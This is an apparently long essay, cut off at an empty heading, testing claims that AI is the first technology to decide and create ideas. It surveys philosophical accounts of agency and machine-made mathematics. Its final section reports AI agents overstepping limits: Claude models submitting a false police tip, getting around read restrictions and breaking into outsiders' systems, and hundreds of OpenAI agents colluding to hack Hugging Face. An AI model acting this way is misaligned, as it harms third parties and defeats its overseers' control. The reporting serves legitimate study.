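| Fixed rule | Which action suits the case | The rule and the possible actions | Phalanx, MCAS, Knight's order program, Robodebt |
| Learned rule | An action, by a rule derived from past cases | The cases and the measure of success | Credit scorecards, Samuel's checkers program |
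| Self-set subgoals | The steps towards a goal | The final goal and the possible actions | Shakey, Remote Agent |

A credit scorecard only partly counts as a machine that learned its rules, because statisticians derived the points and the machine merely applied them. Samuel's checkers program adjusted its own weights as it played. By the 1990s banks were using neural networks, programs that adjust themselves to fit examples, to read the handwritten amounts on cheques.

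The Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot, from 1966 to 1972. When researchers told it to push a block off a platform it could not climb, its planning program added a step they had not specified, which was to push a ramp into place first. In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent run the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of several days. Controllers gave it general goals, and it chose which equipment to use and when, and made new plans when they simulated faults. A programming error interrupted the experiment, and people on the ground had to step in.

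All four rungs were therefore in use before large language models, and the three failures all involved machines on the fixed-rule rung. Even a machine low on the ladder can do great harm, and it may only need to act quickly, or on very many people, under a rule that nobody has checked properly.

Harari's claim that AI was the first technology to decide is therefore hard to defend, even under a strict definition that requires a program to set its own intermediate goals. Shakey did this half a century before ChatGPT.

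Shakey and Remote Agent could plan only with actions that programmers had described in advance, including what each action required and what it would change. Shakey could use a ramp because somebody had put ramps into its model of the world. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an AI agent for help with a conference paper. Ideally, the agent would split the job into finding highly cited papers, looking up information and writing an outline, without a programmer having modeled that task beforehand. At the highest of their five levels of AI agent, the program also writes and runs new code, so people no longer supply even the full list of possible actions.

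## What makes something an agent, and does current AI qualify?

Harari defines an agent as an entity that makes decisions, which is so broad that a thermostat might qualify. Margaryan sets stricter conditions, including the capacity to examine oneself, and a dog might fail them. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed many other tests. The differences are easiest to see when the tests are applied to the same three machines: a thermostat, a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions, and a language-model agent told to fix a software bug.

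A language model by itself only continues a text. *Transforming Agency* (2024) describes how engineers turn it into an agent by adding software that lets it keep notes from one step to the next, prompts it to plan and check its results, and connects it to tools such as a web browser or a programming console. The paper compares the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and acts on notes he has left for himself. In the software task, the agent might read the fault report, edit a file, run the tests and try something else if they fail.

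### Beliefs and desires

Most philosophers have defined an agent as something that can act intentionally. In the version associated with Donald Davidson, a movement is an action if the person's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. A woman acts when she steps into a doorway because she wants to stay dry and believes it will rain, but not when the wind blows her into it.

The thermostat fails this test because it has no beliefs. For the other two machines, the answer depends on what a belief is. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) adopts a definition of belief meant to cover animals and machines as well as people. The system must store information separately from its goals, combine it with other information and other goals, represent objects and their properties, and revise the information when new evidence arrives. The chess program has detailed information about the board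 but can use it only to win at chess. The language-model agent comes closer to meeting the definition. If a test shows that the fault is not in the file it first picked, the agent can look elsewhere and use the same finding to write an explanation for the customer.

Dung thinks a system with such beliefs is an intentional agent if it can also consider its reasons and accept or reject them. A language model can write a critique of its own reasons, but this is weak evidence that it has that ability, because the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that produced its behaviour.

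Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that accounts based on beliefs and desires are modeled on humans and so exclude most animals too. This objection is weaker against a definition like Dung's, which does not require beliefs exactly like ours.

### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. People can apply the laws of physics (the *physical stance*), rely on what the system was built to do (the *design stance*), or work out what it would do if it had certain beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them (the *intentional stance*). Dennett avoided asking what goes on inside the system and held that it has goals if people can predict it well from the intentional stance.

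An opponent who assumes that a chess program wants to capture the queen will often predict its next move correctly, though nobody could predict that move from the voltages in the program's chips. The same approach works for language-model agents. Dennett included the thermostat as the simplest case, although a description of its design predicts its behavior just as well. Dung excludes a pocket calculator because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state.

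One worry is that the answer then depends on how much the observer knows, since an engineer with enough time could explain the behaviour without mentioning goals. Dung replies that the behavioural pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it to make predictions. An engineer who traced every voltage would still see the program go after the queen in game after game.

### Living things

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start from biology. They set three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

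- *Individuality*: the system itself creates and maintains the boundary between it and its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: at least some of the time, the system actively changes the terms on which it interacts with its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: it regulates the interaction by norms that its own organization produces, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions, because it builds its own membrane, drives its own movement and needs the sugar to survive. A person's Parkinson's tremor meets the first two conditions but not the third, because it serves no norm. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits by its own standard, but it doesn't meet the second condition because the mother provides the warmth.

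Asymmetry is the hardest condition to state precisely. Barandiaran and colleagues reject the idea that an agent must supply the energy for its action, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. They also point out that a diver and a person who falls off the same cliff move through the air in nearly the same way. In simplified form, they write the difference as

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*), d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*), Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

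where *S* is the state of the agent, *E* the state of its surroundings and *p* a condition on which their interaction depends, such as whether the diver's feet are on the rock. *S* and *E* affect each other throughout, but for a short time the change in *p* depends on *S* alone. That is when the diver jumps.

The thermostat and the chess program do not qualify as agents because people made them, maintain them and chose their goals. *Transforming Agency* reaches a similar conclusion about language models. People keep them running, and it is unclear whether "the system" is the model, the hardware or the text they process. Engineers also chose the measure of error that sets their training goals. Language models partly meet the asymmetry condition when engineers turn them into AI agents, because each output becomes part of the next input and helps steer what follows.

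A bacterium qualifies as an agent by this standard, but a program that can rewrite a company's software does not. The conditions therefore do little to identify which systems can do damage, though Barandiaran and colleagues did not design them for that purpose.

### Interaction and learning

In 2004, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed three conditions for agency that a machine can meet without being alive or having mental states. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) lists them as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other, autonomous if it can change its state without an immediate outside cause, and adaptable if its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

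The thermostat interacts with the room but changes state only when the temperature does, so it is not autonomous in this sense. The chess program goes through many internal states while it searches, but it is adaptable only if it learns from its games, as Samuel's checkers program did. The language-model agent qualifies if what it learns during the task counts as a change to its rules. Floridi has more recently described systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence", according to *Transforming Agency*.

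### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test of agency. An agent is a system that would settle on different behaviour if its actions had different effects and it could find out about the change. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would be the same size even if the pipe were wider.

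In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. There is cheese on the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time and on the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for only 75 per cent of the time and slides to the opposite one otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

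compared with 0.30 if it heads left. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will head left, away from the likely place of the cheese. If it keeps heading right, it was not choosing its direction for the sake of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments like this can identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are the goals that those decisions serve.

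If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the old thermostat will turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. For the same reason, they generally count a program's training as an agent, but not a finished program that can no longer learn.

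The chess program is harder to classify. If tournament organizers announced that the checkmated player wins, the program would go on playing as before. But if a programmer entered the new rule, the same search would choose very different moves. The classification depends on whether entering the rule gives the program new information or makes it a different program.

The language-model agent has also finished its main training, but anyone can give it new information in ordinary words. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in *Agency from a causal perspective* that people can teach language models some things in the prompt. If the user mentions that running the tests will delete customers' data, a capable agent will look for another way to check its work. An agent that does so passes, at least within that task.

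### Degrees of agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, do not draw a line between agents and other systems. They name four characteristics that increase agency, especially in combination:

- *Underspecification*: how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- *Directness of impact*: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
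- *Goal-directedness*: how far it behaves as if people had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or on predictions about the distant future.

Someone using a search engine to survey the research on a subject has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the summary, whereas a more agentic system can do all of this when given only the subject. Many factory robots have operational autonomy, meaning that they run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues deny that they have agency, because they affect only the product they are making.

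Dung keeps most of this list but rates each system separately on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Autonomy means working without someone else's intervention and, at higher levels, relying on what the system has learned. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help, and intentionality is acting for reasons. On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system scores higher on a different dimension, there may be no answer to which is more of an agent.

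On Dung's account, the thermostat scores higher on efficacy than a language model that only produces text, because the thermostat can warm a room without help while the model needs a person to act on its output. Dung also counts planning only if the system has learned which steps are useful, so AlphaGo gets credit for looking many moves ahead, but a chess program whose scoring rules were written by hand does not.

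Recent work mostly favours such scales. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, recommends several dimensions instead of one official definition. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades systems partly by how complex their goals are. A chess program's only goal is to win, while a software agent may have to repair a fault in a program without slowing it down or breaking its other features.

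Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil still want a threshold for agency. They argue that we rely on machines but trust agents, so we should keep fail-safes around anything that is merely like an agent. But companies also keep fail-safes, such as spending limits and second signatures, around human employees. How much freedom to allow a system depends on its record, whether or not it meets a definition of agency.

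### Does agency depend on the observer?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no one can test whether a system is an agent without first making certain choices. The paper adapts the biological account into four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. To apply these conditions, an observer must choose where the boundary lies, which causes to consider, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adjustment. The paper calls these choices a *reference frame*.

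Goals show the difficulty best, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who try to infer a system's goals from its behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. If they assume that every outcome is worth zero to the system, no action is worse than any other, so any behaviour fits the assumption. They need a further principle to rule out such useless answers.

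Whether a language-model agent counts as adapting also depends on the choice of frame. Within a task, the agent changes its plan when a test fails. But someone could also describe the model as a fixed rule that turns text into probabilities for the next word. Under that description, the failed test is more input text for the same rule.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on a frame of reference, it is a property of the observer's perspective and not an objective feature of the system. The objection seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who measure a train's speed relative to the ground should get the same answer. But the comparison only partly helps Abel and colleagues, who leave the mathematics for later work. Physicists have exact rules for converting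 speed between frames, while nobody has such rules for agency.

### The verdicts

The table applies all the tests to the three machines. Some entries are inferences from the stated conditions, because nobody has applied every test to every case.

| Test | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent on a software task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires cause the action | No | Probably not | Disputed |
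| Intentional stance | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Individuality, asymmetry and normativity | No | No | No, though it partly meets the asymmetry condition |
| Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability | No | Only if it learns from its games | Yes, if learning within the task counts |
| Different behaviour if actions had different effects | No, unless the design process counts as part of it | Only if entering new rules counts as informing it | Yes, if it changes course when it learns of the new effects |
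| Four characteristics in degrees | Very low overall, despite its direct impact | High in planning, low in direct impact | High in all four if it works unsupervised on a long task |
| Five-part profile | Minimal goals and some efficacy | Clear goals, with planning only if learned | Goals, planning and efficacy, with intentionality disputed |
| Reference frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

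### The case against machine agency

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI lacks genuine agency because it works within objectives that people programmed. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil similarly argue that although a Mars rover does remarkable things by itself, it is not up to the rover whether to explore Mars, whereas it is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table.

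The origin of a goal cannot alone settle whether something is an agent. Evolution gave cats many of their goals, and employees pursue goals set by their employers. The objection is more convincing if it concerns what happens after the goal is given. A cat acquires new preferences during its life, and an employee can refuse an assignment or resign. The software agent chooses its own intermediate steps but usually takes its final goal from the user. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also require that an agent's conduct reflect what it has learned and achieved as an individual. An agent that starts every task from the same trained model, with no record of earlier tasks, has very little individual history to draw on. Engineers can give it more by letting it keep its notes from one task to the next.

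Another objection is that the machine has nothing to lose. A programmer who deletes a customer's database may lose her job, but a software agent that makes the same mistake loses nothing. This is a good reason not to rely on threats or a sense of duty to keep the agent careful. But it does not show that the agent will pursue its goal less effectively, since a chess program beats people despite having nothing to lose.

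The most practical objection to talk of machine agency is that it hides the people responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, discuss the Volkswagen fraud, which American regulators exposed in 2015. The company had sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Johnson and Verdicchio say that the software had *causal agency*, similar to Pickering's material agency, because it contributed to the result. They reserve *intentional agency* for people. The fraud needed both, so they attribute it to a combination of designers, users and software, which they call *triadic agency*. Saying only that the software cheated leaves out the engineers who wrote it and the managers who wanted it, although American courts sent an engineer and a manager to prison in 2017.

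### What denying agency can hide

Chan and colleagues agree that people remain responsible, just as an employer can be liable for hiring a careless worker who does damage. But they reject Johnson and Verdicchio's earlier claim that designers control what their programs do. Volkswagen's engineers intended their software to behave as it did, but a system that works out for itself how to reach a goal can do things nobody specified, even when it has no bug. Chan and colleagues add that people who think AI cannot have agency will fail to notice when they hand over their own.

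*(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao et al., 2026) describes how this can happen in software work. An agent that adds a feature also determines how long the feature keeps users' data and whether personal details go into the logs. A developer then approves the whole change, perhaps without anyone having deliberately made either choice. The paper recommends that teams decide in advance which choices an agent must refer to a person, keep each change small enough to review, and record who approved what.

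A team could follow all of this advice without calling the program an agent. Robodebt also shows that officials can hand over decisions to a simple averaging rule that hardly anyone would call an agent. Chan and colleagues therefore give a good reason to watch for such handovers, but a weaker reason to use the word "agent". The word is still useful as a warning that the program will make choices its instructions do not cover.

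Lawyers may not have to choose between treating AI as an actor and treating it as a tool. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts can treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the system a legal person, and can still hold people responsible.

### Which disagreements are about facts?

Some of these disputes are about words. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that a model trained only to imitate human text has no goals and typically acquires them in later training, when people rate its answers. Dung thinks that the best way to predict such a model, if it is complex enough, is to treat it as having the goal of predicting text accurately. People who hold these two views could still agree on every word the model will produce. The dispute over whether an agent must have something to lose is also about words,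 at least for anyone who wants a definition mainly because it is useful. Dung notes that others think agency has a nature of its own, which a definition can get right or wrong, so for them even this dispute is about a fact.

Other disagreements are factual on any view, and experiments can help settle them. Researchers can tell a software agent that an action now has a different effect and see whether it changes its plan. They can alter the reasons it has written down and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes also examining how firmly a system keeps its preferences from task to task, how far it proceeds without asking for clarification, and whether it keeps pursuing a goal when its initial approaches fail. The past behaviour of such systems outside experiments is also evidence.

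*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that grades a system's sense of purpose from level 0, where it only reacts, to level 4, where it sustains goals of its own in different settings. At level 1, the system can repeat its goal, but people can easily divert it. Part of the test is whether the system keeps its goal when someone deliberately tries to change it. A high score could therefore mean that a stranger cannot hijack the system, or that its owner cannot correct it. Anyone who uses the grades to decide how closely to supervise a system would need to test for these two possibilities separately.

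## Can machines produce new ideas, and had any done so before?

Harari also says that AI is the first technology to create ideas, which conflicts with an older view of what computers can do. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote in *Notes by the Translator* that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She did expect it to help with discovery, though people would still supply the ideas. It might compose elaborate music if somebody expressed the rules of harmony in a suitable form, and mathematicians who rearranged their formulas for the engine would see their subject differently.

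The British mathematician Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace a century later. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how anyone could be certain that their original work had not simply grown from what their teachers taught them. He also discussed a weaker version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do.

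Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since a simple device can also surprise its owner by malfunctioning. Turing's point that a person's original work may grow out of what teachers taught them is more useful. If original work had to owe nothing to anyone else, no mathematician would ever have done any. It is fairer to judge a machine's result by whether it was new to everyone, whether it was worth having, and how much of the work people had done before the machine started.

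### From the Logic Theorist to AlphaGo

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw tested a program called the Logic Theorist on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter, and for one of them it found a shorter proof than the book's. That theorem says that if "p or q" implies "p or r", then either p is true or q implies r. Only the proof was new, since Whitehead and Russell had already chosen and proved the theorem, and the programmers supplied the permitted steps and the strategy of working backwards from the goal. They submitted the proof to a journal with the program as a co-author, and the journal rejected it.

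Nobody knew the answer to a question that Herbert Robbins asked in 1933. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Robbins wondered whether all of it follows from three rules: that order makes no difference to "or", that grouping makes no difference either, and that

not(not(*x* or *y*) or not(*x* or not *y*)) = *x*.

The logician Alfred Tarski was among those who tried and failed to settle whether every Robbins algebra is a Boolean algebra. In October 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, found a proof after about eight days of searching. People had done part of the work. Steve Winker had shown that the answer would be yes if every Robbins algebra met a certain simpler condition, and McCune set the program to derive that condition. The program still answered an open question, and mathematicians could follow its proof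 line by line.

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small ST5 satellites with an antenna whose shape a computer program had produced. Engineers had written the program to generate bent-wire shapes, simulate how well each would transmit, keep the best and vary them over many generations. The winning shape looked like a mangled paper clip. In tests, a pair of evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of the conventional design. The shape was new, but the engineers had chosen the scoring rule, the simulator and the kinds of wire the program could describe. When the planned orbit changed, they had to change the scoring rule themselves.

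AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of its second game against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, in March 2016. Commentators at first suspected a mistake. The program estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand, and went on to win the game. People had fixed the rules, the board and what counts as winning, and had trained the program on about 30 million positions from human games before it practised against itself. But nobody had specified how it should judge a position. In the 1950s, Samuel's checkers program had already adjusted how it judged positions, though it played at a far lower level.

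Each of these programs searched only one kind of possibility. EQP could not have designed an antenna, and the only ideas AlphaGo could produce were moves in Go.

### The results of 2026

Language models can work on any problem that people can describe in words or symbols. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that in May an OpenAI model settled a well-known conjecture about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams also reports that the company solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 results at once in October.

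Another October result came from a model at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method needs about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and theorists assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. In February, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, by Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026), including Virginia Vassilevska Williams, still called this a long-standing barrier. Eight months later, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), lowered the exponent to 1.9992. It also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, from 3 to 2.9995.

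For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent by itself saves about 1 per cent of the steps. The result matters because theorists had used both assumptions to argue that many other problems have no faster solution. Vassilevska Williams and Williams had proved in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that either every problem in a certain group has a faster method of this kind or none does, so the new result means that they all have one. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explained that the Anthropic model had produced the proof and that the two authors had simplified and strengthened it. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

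### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and a standard formula misses that total by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is a million when the limit is a trillion.

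On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

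In his announcement, quoted by Borretti (2026) in *Re*, Alpöge says that as a student he secretly planned to work on this problem decades later, and learned every tool he thought it might need. He also chose the direction of the proof. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. He writes that from there Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

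Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. Mathematicians proved long ago a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's method for that version constructs a function with repeated zeros at each of the points to be counted. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, even counting repeats, which limits the number of points. But repeated zeros are defined through derivatives, and whole numbers have nothing quite like a derivative. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate the repeats with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using √*X* lifts for a sum over numbers up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and he says there were tens of such moments.

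Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concludes that current AI could not have done this without Alpöge. Alpöge gave Claude a great deal of guidance, but that does not show what Claude would have done without it. An earlier attempt offers a rough comparison. In August an Anthropic employee who, according to MindStudio, is not a mathematician asked Claude to tackle the hypothesis and then mostly sent encouragement. Claude failed to prove it but found something else about the Riemann zeta function, which Anthropic called an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged it significant progress on a related problem.

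The August attempt suggests that Claude could find new mathematics without an expert's help and that an expert made a large difference on the hardest problem. But the two attempts were three months apart, and in between OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's method. Alpöge's timeline begins with that announcement. A proper test would give the same model the problem with and without Alpöge's hints, but it is probably too late for that because future models may train on the published proof.

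### Who chose the problem, and who is the author?

People had posed all these famous problems long before a machine solved them. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) regards AI as a tool and would credit people for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts and taking responsibility. He would give no credit for work that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the person did it by hand. This rule is hard to apply to the Riemann proof. Every number theorist already knew the problem, so choosing it required ambition more than originality, and by Alpöge's account Claude made some of the decisive observations. A person's share of the credit would also shrink each time the tools improved.

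Mathematicians have no settled rule for naming authors either. Thousands have signed the June 2026 *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which reserves credit and responsibility for humans. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, published in November, quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, who thinks no human should get credit for OpenAI's solution of the unit-distance problem, although the model used other people's mathematics. OpenAI now signs such papers as a company, Anthropic has listed Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers.

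David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, told Quanta that authorship used to combine several roles: having the idea, writing the text, answering questions about it and being embarrassed by a mistake. A language model can fill some of these roles but not all. A journal can reasonably refuse to list Claude as an author because Claude cannot take responsibility, but the refusal does not show that a person had the idea. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical papers, separates these roles by requiring a person to take responsibility for each paper and to say how much of it they understand.

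### Is solving the same as understanding?

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. One of them, Tao (2026), published their declaration on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems. But they argue that a solution used to be a good sign of understanding because people seldom solved a hard problem without finding a new concept or method that others could learn. This may no longer be true if companies pursue solutions for their own sake. They add that even a correct and original idea from AI will not come alive unless mathematicians develop it and connect it with what they know.

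In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that understanding is the goal but says that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. But specialists understood the separate parts when they wrote them, whereas with the Riemann proof, the experts who read Alpöge's short explanation could not make sense of it.

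The mathematician Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, arguing that a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, and that others can start reading the proof once they have it. Williams expects mathematicians to spend the next few months looking for insights in it.

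The medallists' objection therefore concerns what people gain from a machine's idea, not whether the machine had one. The √*X* suggestion was an idea that Alpöge could recognize and use, regardless of what happens to the other 17 million lines. Tao had expected any proof of the hypothesis to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Mathematicians do not yet know whether this proof contains either.

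### What is new about the ideas of 2026

Machines were producing new ideas long before ChatGPT. Harari could reply that the Logic Theorist, EQP and AlphaGo were all AI, so AI was still the first technology to produce new ideas. But then the break with earlier technology came with the Logic Theorist in 1956, or with EQP in 1996 if shortening a known proof doesn't count as a new idea.

The range and level of the ideas are new. A single kind of program now contributes to number theory, geometry and the theory of algorithms, and nobody has to define the possible moves for each field. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) say in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. The models' best results exceed those of older programs and what experts expected. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis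 might come in 2050.

Harari's words "by itself" are still the weakest part of his claim. These models learned from centuries of human mathematics, and people still asked the questions. Turing compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, because an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in response. In a few minds, one idea leads to a whole theory, and Turing asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. Claude's August result, which nobody had asked for, is a small step in that direction. A machine would go much further if it posed its own question and mathematicians spent years trying to answer it.

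## What have recent AI systems decided and done on their own?

A mathematician who gives Claude a conjecture can judge the result by checking the proof, but someone who gives an agent access to files, websites and servers also has to care how it gets its result. Companies now give agents this access and leave them to do jobs that would take a person hours. The companies' records show how much the agents finish without help, and also some things they did that nobody wanted.

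### Work delegated for hours at a time

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish a task from one of its researchers without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

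The hours are estimates of human effort, so they roughly indicate how many small decisions a researcher hands over with each task. But researchers choose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what agents are good at.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings used in this estimate, which is a reason for caution.

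The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests every agent on real freelance projects that people had been paid to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nobody can raise this score by delegating only the easy jobs, so it is better evidence than OpenAI's figures that the agents themselves improved.

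In all these cases people still set the task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development". Researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

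A completion rate also leaves out how the agent did the job. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. An agent that deployed the fix without asking would have needed less help and might score higher on a measure of unaided work.

### Actions nobody asked for

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around restrictions on what it could read. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal effects.

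In one case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter removed the tip as spam before it reached detectives.

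Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected them to the real internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Such incidents seem rare, although the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and many of the others may have given Claude no opportunity to do anything similar.

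The largest incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

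### What the agents chose and what people had arranged

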